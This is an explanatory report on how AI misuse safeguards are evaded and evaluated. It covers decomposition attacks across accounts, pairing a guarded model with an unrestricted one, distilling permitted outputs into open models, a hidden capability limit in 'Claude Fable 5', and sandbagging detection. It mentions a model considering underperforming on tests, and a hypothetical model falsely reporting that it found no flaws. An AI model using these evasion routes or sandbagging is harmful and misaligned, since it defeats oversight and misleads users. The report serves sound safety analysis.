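The researchers compared Magnet with a detector that judges each session separately and with one that keeps only a user's 20 most suspicious messages. Precision is the share of flags that were correct, and recall is the share of attacks caught. The researchers don't report Magnet's precision directly, but their score combining precision and recall implies that it is about 95 percent.

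| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% |

Most of the improvement comes simply from looking across sessions. Magnet's advantage over the 20-message detector is small, although Magnet held up better when an attacker flooded the history with repeated messages. Magnet can detect only attacks whose components an expert has already listed.

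Magnet's precision would be far lower in real use. If half of the test cases were harmless, Magnet flagged about 3.6 percent of harmless histories. At that rate, with one attacker among every 10,000 users, it would raise about 480 flags for each correct one. It might still be useful for choosing which accounts to review, but not for blocking people automatically.

#### Across many accounts

Magnet also assumes that the attacker uses one account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor for attackers who use several. It reports that standard monitors catch essentially all attacks that occur in one place, at a false-positive rate of 0.05 per session, but do poorly when the evidence is spread over many accounts. The paper's monitor groups each new request with similar ones from all other users, and a second model checks whether the group looks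 like a single attack. This catches more attacks and adds little delay for most users.

But similar requests don't prove that one person is behind them. Three accounts that each ask for a different piece of a dangerous program could belong to three unrelated programmers or to one attacker who will combine the pieces elsewhere. If the provider sees the same text, timing and account details in both cases, no monitor can tell them apart.

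Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, work out what this uncertainty costs. They imagine an ideal monitor that knows exactly what each request provides but not who will combine the answers. If all users appear under new accounts and the attacker gets one attempt at each piece, the lowest attack success rate it can guarantee is

max(0, 1 − B/D)

where B is the number of benign requests that the monitor blocks and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task. The researchers built a test with 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 benign requests for the same pieces, for which D is 1,998. Stopping every attack would therefore mean blocking 17.5 percent of the benign requests. A monitor limited to 1 percent could block about 114, so attacks would still succeed 1 − 114/1,998 = 94 percent of the time.

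Real monitors did slightly worse. Among those that refused at most 1 percent of these benign requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated traffic, the best let 97.6 percent of attacks through. A monitor given perfect information about what each request provided stopped every attack, but only by refusing 22 percent of the benign requests.

Account history can greatly change this result. If honest users keep using accounts the provider recognises, the monitor can apply stricter scrutiny to new accounts. It can then stop every attack while blocking only about 0.8 percent of benign requests, provided attackers get a single attempt. In the same favourable case, attackers who could retry after a block succeeded 37 percent of the time with two attempts and 92 percent with sixteen.

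The result depends on attackers being able to get new accounts freely and on how many honest users request the same pieces. When Sun and colleagues included only one benign request for each attack request, one monitor held the attack success rate to 40 percent on the first attempt while staying within both limits, but the rate reached 84 percent by the fifth attempt.

They conclude that a provider needs further evidence or control, such as reliable links between identities or a real obstacle to creating new ones. This is a strong argument for vetting, which provides both, although verified people could still pool their answers.

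### Pairing a safe model with an unrestricted one

A provider can monitor only its own service. If the attacker does the openly harmful part of the work on another model, the provider may never receive a request that looks suspicious.

The standard demonstration comes from *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), which paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker open model that was more likely to comply. The strong model handled the difficult but harmless parts of a task, and the weak model handled the easy but harmful parts. The strong model therefore never had to fulfill a harmful request.

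One test asked in 300 cases for code that did a useful job but contained a deliberate security flaw, and GPT-4 judged the results. Working alone, none of the three Claude 3 models succeeded more than 3 percent of the time. Each open model tried the task both in one go and by dividing it into steps, and the middle column gives its better result.

| Open model | Alone | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
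| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

The often-quoted jump from 3 to 43 percent is the largest in the table and belongs to Llama 2 70B. Mixtral gained only 6 points. Jones and colleagues found that success generally rose with the ability of either model, but unevenly, with the 13-billion-parameter Llama doing worse than the smaller one. Pairing also helped with writing hacking scripts. Mixtral alone succeeded on 10.8 percent of these tasks and Claude 3 Opus alone on 1.5 percent, but together they succeeded on 21.5 percent.

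#### Pairs of newer models

All of those models are now far behind the frontier. The closest 2026 counterpart is the procedure Sun and colleagues used to build their test. They paired a guarded commercial service with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open Alibaba model whose refusals had been removed. Together, the two completed 262 (53 percent) of 491 harmful programming tasks that commercial models had refused outright.

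Programs checked each piece and the finished result, which is better evidence than another model's opinion. But Sun and colleagues excluded any task that the Qwen model could complete alone, so its success rate alone on the 262 tasks was zero by construction. The 53 percent therefore doesn't measure how much pairing adds on a typical harmful task, which the older experiment tried to measure.

The exploits that Trajectory Labs got from Fable 5.1 with the help of a second model are a smaller example.

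The unrestricted partner is much stronger than it was in 2024. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the most advanced open-weight models tend to trail proprietary ones by only several months. A stronger partner can combine more difficult pieces, which makes the pair more dangerous, but it also needs less help, so the guarded model adds less uplift. Pairing should matter most just after a large advance in proprietary models, before open-weight models catch up.

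A gate that covers a whole subject, as Fable 5's does for biology, offers some protection, because it can also withhold harmless-looking pieces.

### Training an open model on permitted answers

An attacker can also train an open model on a guarded model's answers. The attacker can then use the open model without querying the guarded one, so the provider has no more queries to monitor.

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, tested this with eight chemical-weapons tasks. They collected a frontier model's answers to harmless chemistry questions, removing any about chemicals that might be useful for weapons. They then fine-tuned open models that no longer refused requests. Their main measure was the share of the gap that training closed:

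share recovered = (trained model − original open model) / (frontier model − original open model)

Each term is a score on the harmful tasks. If the open model scored 1, the frontier model 3 and the trained model 2, training would have recovered half the gap.

After training on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8 percent and Llama 3.1 8B recovered 24.7 percent. Training on chemistry textbooks or on the open model's own answers helped little and sometimes made the results worse. So the frontier model's answers contained something the attacker couldn't easily get from those sources.

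Stronger teachers helped more. When Kaunismaa and colleagues used Claude 4 Opus to answer questions about the same chemicals, the share rose to 71.1 percent, still measured against the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than to the newer teacher. The same open model therefore became more dangerous when a better closed one was released. More data also helped. Some tasks kept improving up to 10,000 examples, while others levelled off after 500.

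#### What the safeguards achieved

Safeguards reduced the attacker's benefit by about a third. Training on openly harmful answers recovered 50.9 percent of the gap, compared with 33.7 percent for harmless answers from the same model. A newer teacher model more than offset this reduction, as harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus were more useful to the attacker than harmful ones from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

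The researchers also tried the classifier-guarded system from *Constitutional Classifiers*. It refused 99.92 percent of their harmless synthesis questions, which initially stopped them from collecting data. They then gathered 4,035 answers that the classifier allowed, which used similar chemistry in everyday settings. Training on these recovered 49.0 percent of the gap, about as much as training on answers from an unguarded model, so the classifier did not prevent the attack.

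The effect depended on the subject. General biology recovered 16.9 percent and inorganic chemistry 11.2 percent, so a provider wouldn't have to restrict all of science, but it would have to restrict a field close to the dangerous one. That would hinder chemists who work in that field.

A language model scored each answer by comparing it with reference answers, and its judgments matched those of human experts on 88 percent of pairs. But it detected only about half of the mistakes that the researchers planted, and one wrong solvent can ruin a chemical procedure. Recovering 39 percent of the score gap therefore doesn't mean gaining 39 percent of the ability to make a weapon.

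Fable 5's distillation classifier and its fallback for chemistry may make this attack harder, because an attacker would usually be training on the weaker fallback model's outputs. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest vetting users before giving them access to advanced scientific capabilities, and testing how much open models improve from this kind of training before releasing them. The risk grows with each new model whose outputs attackers can use, so a developer would need to repeat that test long after publishing the weights.

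### Combining restrictions in one model

Developers face a different composition problem when one model serves people with different permissions. A user might need both a biology and a chemistry restriction. Vanagas and colleagues studied this using rank gating, which lowers the privilege level of chosen tables in the weights.

They arrange the possible settings in a lattice, a mathematical structure in which any two settings have a "meet" below them and a "join" above them. One setting is below another if none of its tables has a higher level. The meet takes the lower level for each table, and the join takes the higher. Here is an example with three tables and ten levels:

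| | Table 1 | Table 2 | Table 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology restriction | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Chemistry restriction | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Meet | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Join | 10 | 10 | 8 |

A user under both restrictions gets the meet of the two. If two users share answers and each is under a different one of the restrictions, the standard is the join, which is the lowest setting that allows everything either of them can do.

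#### When security composes

The security theorem depends on an assumption called monotone elicitation, which says that lowering privilege never improves a model's score. In symbols, if setting c is below setting c′, then

score(c) ≤ score(c′)

The meet of two settings is below both of them, so it can't score higher on a dangerous subject than either one. For example, if a biology restriction works, adding a chemistry restriction can't undo it.

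The assumption was false in many individual cases. The researchers made 2,016 measurements on Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, each time lowering a single table and scoring one group of questions. The score rose in 383 of them, by as much as 4.3 points. But the theorem requires the assumption only where restrictions are combined. On fresh questions, no combination undid more than 2.4 points of suppression, and none of those increases in score was statistically significant. A weaker guarantee therefore held in these tests. If one restriction kept a subject's score within 5 points of guessing, adding others would keep it within 7.4.

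The theorem gives no such protection against users who share answers. If one user can ask about biology and another about chemistry, they can pass questions to each other, so together they do at least as well in each subject as the better of the two. Vanagas and colleagues therefore require developers to check the join for any subject that no one in the group should have access to.

In the experiment, several pairs of restrictions lowered entirely different tables, so the join of each pair was the unrestricted model. The proof shows only that the separate restrictions can't rule out two users reaching the unrestricted model's level by sharing answers. It doesn't show that they would reach it, since neither user can run the joined setting.

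#### Results on Qwen3-1.7B

The table shows how many percentage points each restriction took off the model's score on fresh WMDP questions. A minus sign means the score rose. The last column shows the increase in perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. Vanagas and colleagues had set a limit of 10 percent on this increase.

| Restriction | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | Increase in perplexity |
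|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 9% |
| Chemistry | 3.9 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Cybersecurity | 3.8 | 4.9 | −1.0 | 12% |
| Biology and chemistry | 6.8 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 18% |
| All three | 6.1 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 37% |

Combining restrictions usually strengthened them, as the theorem suggests, but they were weak to begin with. The unrestricted model scored 40.1 points above guessing in biology, and the biology restriction removed only 3.8 of those points. It reduced chemistry performance slightly more than biology performance, so it wasn't very selective either. Every combination of two or three restrictions in this experiment exceeded the perplexity limit.

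The search found no usable gate for cybersecurity, because even the candidate that raised perplexity least exceeded the limit. This doesn't prove that cybersecurity knowledge is inseparable from the model's other knowledge, because the model knew less about cybersecurity to start with and so had fewer correct answers to lose. When the researchers compared only questions that the unrestricted model had answered correctly, cybersecurity responded much like biology, and chemistry was unusually easy to suppress.

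They repeated the experiment on SmolLM2-1.7B, another small open model, and again found no cyber gate within the limit. The chemistry restriction raised the chemistry score by about 4 points.

#### Why usefulness doesn't compose

Restrictions that each look harmless can still do serious damage together. Suppose a model prefers the right answer to a history question by a margin of 1.0, and each of two restrictions reduces that margin by 0.6. Under either restriction alone, the margin is

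1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4

and the model still answers correctly. Under both, it is

1.0 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2

and the model picks a wrong answer. The restrictions haven't interacted in any strange way, because their effects simply add up. A test score records only whether each answer is right, so it doesn't show how much of the margin the first restriction used up.

If every question in a test had the same margin, the model would score 100 percent under each restriction alone and zero under both together. Vanagas and colleagues conclude that no formula based on the separate losses can give a useful limit on the combined loss.

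Combining restrictions did little additional damage to Qwen3-1.7B but much more to SmolLM2. Of the 92 questions that Qwen3-1.7B still answered correctly under a biology restriction and a chemistry restriction applied separately, it missed 3 when the two were combined. In SmolLM2, no single restriction lowered the score on unrelated subjects, such as philosophy and history, by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1 points.

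The margin argument doesn't depend on rank gating, so it's a reason for caution with any method that lets developers combine restrictions. Ten restrictions allow 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations, and testing the ten separately wouldn't show which combinations leave honest users with a working model. Recording margins as well as scores would give some warning by showing how many correct answers are close to becoming wrong.

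## Should users know when a model is holding back?

A weakened model may give a worse answer, and the user may have no way of knowing that a gate caused it. When Claude Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026, Anthropic had deliberately set it to give less effective help with building frontier language models, without telling the user.

### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in Fable 5's 319-page system card. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original text, which Anthropic has since replaced. The safeguard covered work such as building the systems that train large models, spreading training over many machines and designing chips for machine learning. Flagged requests in other restricted subjects went visibly to a weaker model. For these ones, Fable 5 would keep answering, and Anthropic would limit its effectiveness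 through methods such as the following:

- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives. For example, the provider could add an instruction to keep the answer general, which the user wouldn't see.
- **Steering vectors** are fixed sets of numbers that the provider adds to the model's activations as it runs. They push the model towards a particular behaviour, in the same way that adding the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests.
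- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small number of weights, often in an add-on such as a LoRA adapter, and leaves the rest alone. A provider could train an add-on that makes the model worse at one subject, then switch it on only for flagged requests.

The card gave these as examples and didn't say which of them Fable 5 used.

Anthropic originally estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. That is about 3,000 in every 10 million requests, if Anthropic measured traffic in requests. Some reports give a higher figure, including Noqta's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Fable 5's Hidden Safeguards After Developer Backlash* (2026), which gives 0.05 percent and credits Fortune. Fortune's own article on the reversal, Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026), gives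 0.03 percent. The revised card does not give the share of traffic affected.

Many users would have missed the disclosure. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) points out that Anthropic's launch post listed the subjects its classifiers covered, left this one out, and said users would be told whenever a fallback occurred. A customer who read only the post would reasonably have concluded that Fable 5 had no hidden limits.

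### The reversal

AI researchers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the safeguard "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". Goldman reports that the critics included AI safety researchers who usually side with Anthropic.

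Anthropic gave way the next day. It said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. From that week, it would handle flagged requests with the same visible fallback as in cybersecurity and biology. The company revised the system card on June 11. (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, describes the original safeguard as switching to a less capable model, but that was the replacement.)

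Anthropic changed only how the restriction worked, and frontier development remained restricted. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the notice but wanted the company to drop the category.

### Why a company might hide a limit

According to Anthropic's explanation, which thezvi reproduces, people can probe a visible safeguard. An attacker learns from each notice that a particular wording failed, and can keep rewording the request until the notice stops appearing. To withstand this, the classifier needs a wide safety margin. A hidden safeguard gives attackers much less information, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly and release the model sooner. The company warned that making the safeguard visible would cause more false positives while it improved the classifier.

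The advantage is real, and a rough calculation shows its size. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 60 percent of the time at full strength and 50 percent of the time when weakened. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a tester needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

attempts on each version, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. Here that is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 384 attempts. With a visible gate, the tester needs only one attempt to find out whether a wording gets through.

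*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* mentions an automated attack from the UK AI Security Institute that improves its prompts based on whether a classifier flags them. An attack like that would work less well if each attempt produced a plausible answer of uncertain quality.

It is less clear how well this would work against the actors Anthropic worried about. In the comments on that post, one reader argued that a Chinese laboratory would soon learn to recognise the weakened answers, so the safeguard would mostly fool ordinary people. Another replied that a laboratory that had never seen the model at full strength would have nothing to compare them with. The second reader has a point, but a large laboratory can afford hundreds of test runs and may find wordings that the classifier misses. An independent researcher is less likely to have the time or money for this.

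Hidden limits also harm honest users in a way that a refusal doesn't. The same post asks why Anthropic didn't use hidden limits for cybersecurity if they resist jailbreaks so well. Fable 5 could then falsely report that it had searched for flaws and found none. One good reason not to do this is that the volunteer who maintains an image viewer would believe the report and release unsafe software. After a refusal, she would at least know to check the code another way.

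### Why users object

The 384 attempts are as much an obstacle for an honest user as for an attacker. She usually has one answer to one question, and if it is poor, she can't tell whether the problem was hard, her prompt was unclear or Anthropic had weakened the model. mkotlikov argues in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that users can work around a visible false positive but can't detect a silent one.

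Hidden safeguards can also distort research. Suppose a scientist asks Fable 5 to write code for two training methods she wants to compare. If the classifier flags only one of the requests, that method gets worse code and loses the comparison, and she may publish the wrong conclusion. Safety researchers had particular reason to worry, because much of their work involves training models and resembles frontier development. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that its author asked many friends in the field whether the safeguard would affect their work, and almost none could tell.

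Hiding the safeguard also removes a way of correcting it. Users saw Fable 5's biology fallbacks and complained, and Anthropic then retrained the classifier. Users can't report a false positive they don't know about, and the company could gradually widen a hidden limit without outsiders noticing.

Even at a rate of 0.03 percent, a hidden limit makes everyone who works near the restricted subject wonder about their answers. thezvi argues that openly downgrading ten times as many requests would be less disruptive than leaving users to doubt the answers to 3 percent of their queries. This argument is persuasive, and it weakens Anthropic's main case for secrecy, because a hidden limit's narrowness helps only users who trust the company's figures.

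thezvi also defends Anthropic on one point, noting that every AI company's training inhibits some answers in ways that users can't see. That is true, but such training affects everyone who uses the model, so outsiders can test for it and publish what they find. A limit that applies only to flagged requests could leave two users with different models under the same name.

### Handicapping rivals

Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this safeguard, since its competitors build frontier models. The company justified it on safety grounds, saying it didn't want to speed up developers whose systems might pose similar risks without adequate safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it worried most about people likely to ignore the terms. After the reversal it added a national-security reason, which according to Quiroz-Gutierrez was to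 stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their own chips.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research. He argued that if the aim is to slow AI development, the leading laboratory should stop using its model for such research and let everyone else use it. His proposal would slow the leader, but it would not address Anthropic's stated worry that less careful developers might catch up.

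thezvi considers it legitimate for a company to keep its product from helping rivals, and many businesses would agree. But a customer who knows about such a restriction can buy another model. A hidden one costs competitors time and money while they continue to pay for the service, and neither customers nor regulators could easily check whether the company was applying it for safety or for profit.

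Hidden limits could also conceal a model's own misbehaviour. Anthropic's risk assessment for Fable 5 includes the possibility that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI companies, and thezvi notes the tension between that concern and the new restrictions. If Anthropic deliberately weakens the model's help with some of that research, a customer who notices suspicious errors may attribute them to the safeguard and not report them.

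In late November, users again complained that Claude was sabotaging their work, including AI research. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied training it to do so. According to Levytam's *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (2026), the company said it had removed Fable 5's undisclosed safeguards in June and attributed some of the new reports to the model being overcautious. That explanation may well be right, but after the June episode users have less reason to take the company's word for it, and they can't easily check.

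### Concerns about the model's welfare

The revised system card also discusses whether the first version of the safeguard might have been bad for the model. Anthropic says that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5, which it compares to "answer thrashing", an earlier problem in which a model struggles to settle on an answer. The company then monitored the model's text and probes of its activations for signs of distress. The version it launched showed no more of these signs than the model without the safeguard.

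The other concern was whether the safeguard went against the model's preferences. Anthropic gave Claude models internal documents about the plan and then interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several objections, and the company says it had resolved the central ones by launch. Mythos 5 preferred the visible replacement, though it expressed some concerns about that too.

It's hard to know how much weight to give these findings, because nobody knows whether language models have experiences that matter morally. According to the same card, Mythos 5 expresses unusual scepticism about its self-reports. But the reasoning failures matter in practice even if the model feels nothing, because they show that modifying a model as it runs can disrupt more than the targeted skill.

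### Answers that are hard to learn from

A provider might also make its model's answers less useful for training other models while keeping them useful to readers. This would defend against people who train an open model on a guarded model's permitted outputs. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani et al., 2025) proposes a method for doing this with reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its final answer, which are especially good training material.

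A language model writes by choosing one token at a time from a list of probabilities. Antidistillation sampling changes the choice to favour tokens that would harm a model trained on them. Each candidate token x gets the score

score(x) = log p(x) / τ + λ Δ(x)

and the system picks a token with probability proportional to e^score. Here p(x) is the probability that the original model (the teacher) gives to x, τ controls how random the choice is, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Δ(x) estimates how much a copying model (the student) would suffer from learning x.

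Suppose the teacher gives one word a probability of 50 percent and another 40 percent, with τ = 1. If λΔ is 0 for the first word and 0.5 for the second, their weights become 0.5 and 0.4 × e^0.5 ≈ 0.66. The second word's share of the choices between the two rises from 44 percent to 57 percent. A word to which the teacher gives almost no probability would remain very unlikely, so the text stays sensible.

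To estimate Δ(x), the provider uses a small stand-in for the student, because it doesn't know which model the copier will train. Let θ be the stand-in's weights, q(x; θ) the probability it gives to x, and L its error on a task the provider wants to protect. Learning x moves θ in the direction that makes x more likely, so it changes L in proportion to

Δ(x) = ∇L · ∇log q(x; θ)

where ∇ marks a gradient. Working this out separately for every possible token would be far too slow. But the same quantity is the rate at which log q(x; θ) changes as the weights move along ∇L, so the provider can nudge the stand-in a small distance ε in that direction and compare:

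Δ(x) ≈ [log q(x; θ + ε∇L) − log q(x; θ)] / ε

This gives the value for all tokens at once. The provider calculates ∇L in advance, and each new token then takes only two extra runs of the small model.

Savani and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, using a teacher with 7 billion weights. At similar teacher accuracy, students learned much less from the altered traces than from ordinary ones. This held even though the student came from a different model family than the stand-in. However, a stronger setting also makes the teacher less accurate for honest readers.

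In later work, *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites the traces after the model has produced them, removing the model's asides to itself and reordering its intermediate conclusions. A student model with 32 billion weights scored 46.9 percent on a mathematics competition after training on the rewritten traces, compared with 54.2 percent after training on the originals. That would slow down someone copying the model but hardly stop them. They could also use another model to rewrite the traces again, or train only on the final answers.

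These methods are easier to justify than Fable 5's hidden safeguard, because an ordinary reader still usually gets a correct and useful answer. The provider could also announce them without helping attackers much, since they don't depend on a classifier that attackers can probe. But they affect both rivals and university researchers who have permission to train on the outputs, and those researchers would need to know about them.

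### What hidden limits do to evaluation

Even the visible safeguards made Fable 5 hard for independent testers to measure. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how they had to choose between counting a refusal as a failure and letting Opus 4.8 answer instead. The evaluation company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.2 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. When refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.6 percent and the model dropped from second place to 94th.

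The testers who ran Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, could at least separate the two models' work by searching the logs for the moments when Opus 4.8 took over. The pass rate was 22.8 percent on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6 percent on tasks in which Opus 4.8 played a part. If the limit were hidden, the logs would not record when it applied, and the testers would report a single score for a mixture of full-strength and weakened answers. This would most affect the scores for AI research, which safety evaluators use to judge whether a model could speed up AI development.

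Evaluators call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging. They mostly worry that a model will do it to hide a dangerous ability, but a developer could cause it too, and the password-locked models showed how easily training can produce it. Tests of ways to detect it have had mixed results. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice et al., 2024) found that adding random noise to the weights can raise a sandbagging model's score, whereas it normally lowers the score of a model that isn't sandbagging.

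*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, describes a harder test. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed on cue, and a second team tried to identify the underperforming ones but couldn't do so reliably. Methods that used only the models' answers failed when a sandbagger convincingly imitated a weaker model. Probes of the activations showed some promise, but the first team's training could make them give wrong results.

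Further training worked best at recovering the hidden ability. A single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been holding back. An evaluator who mainly wants to know what a model can do should therefore train it on the task before testing it, even without signs of sandbagging.

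The problem also arises in real evaluations. Anthropic tested Mythos 5's knowledge of biological weapons with a version trained not to refuse. It found that, on a small fraction of the tasks, this version still considered refusing or underperforming. The company judged that this didn't significantly affect its conclusions.

Anthropic could investigate because it had the weights. Fable 5's customers couldn't add noise to the weights or read the activations, so they could only compare answers. That approach failed when a sandbagging model imitated a weaker one. Customers mostly depend on the provider to tell them when a hosted model is holding back.
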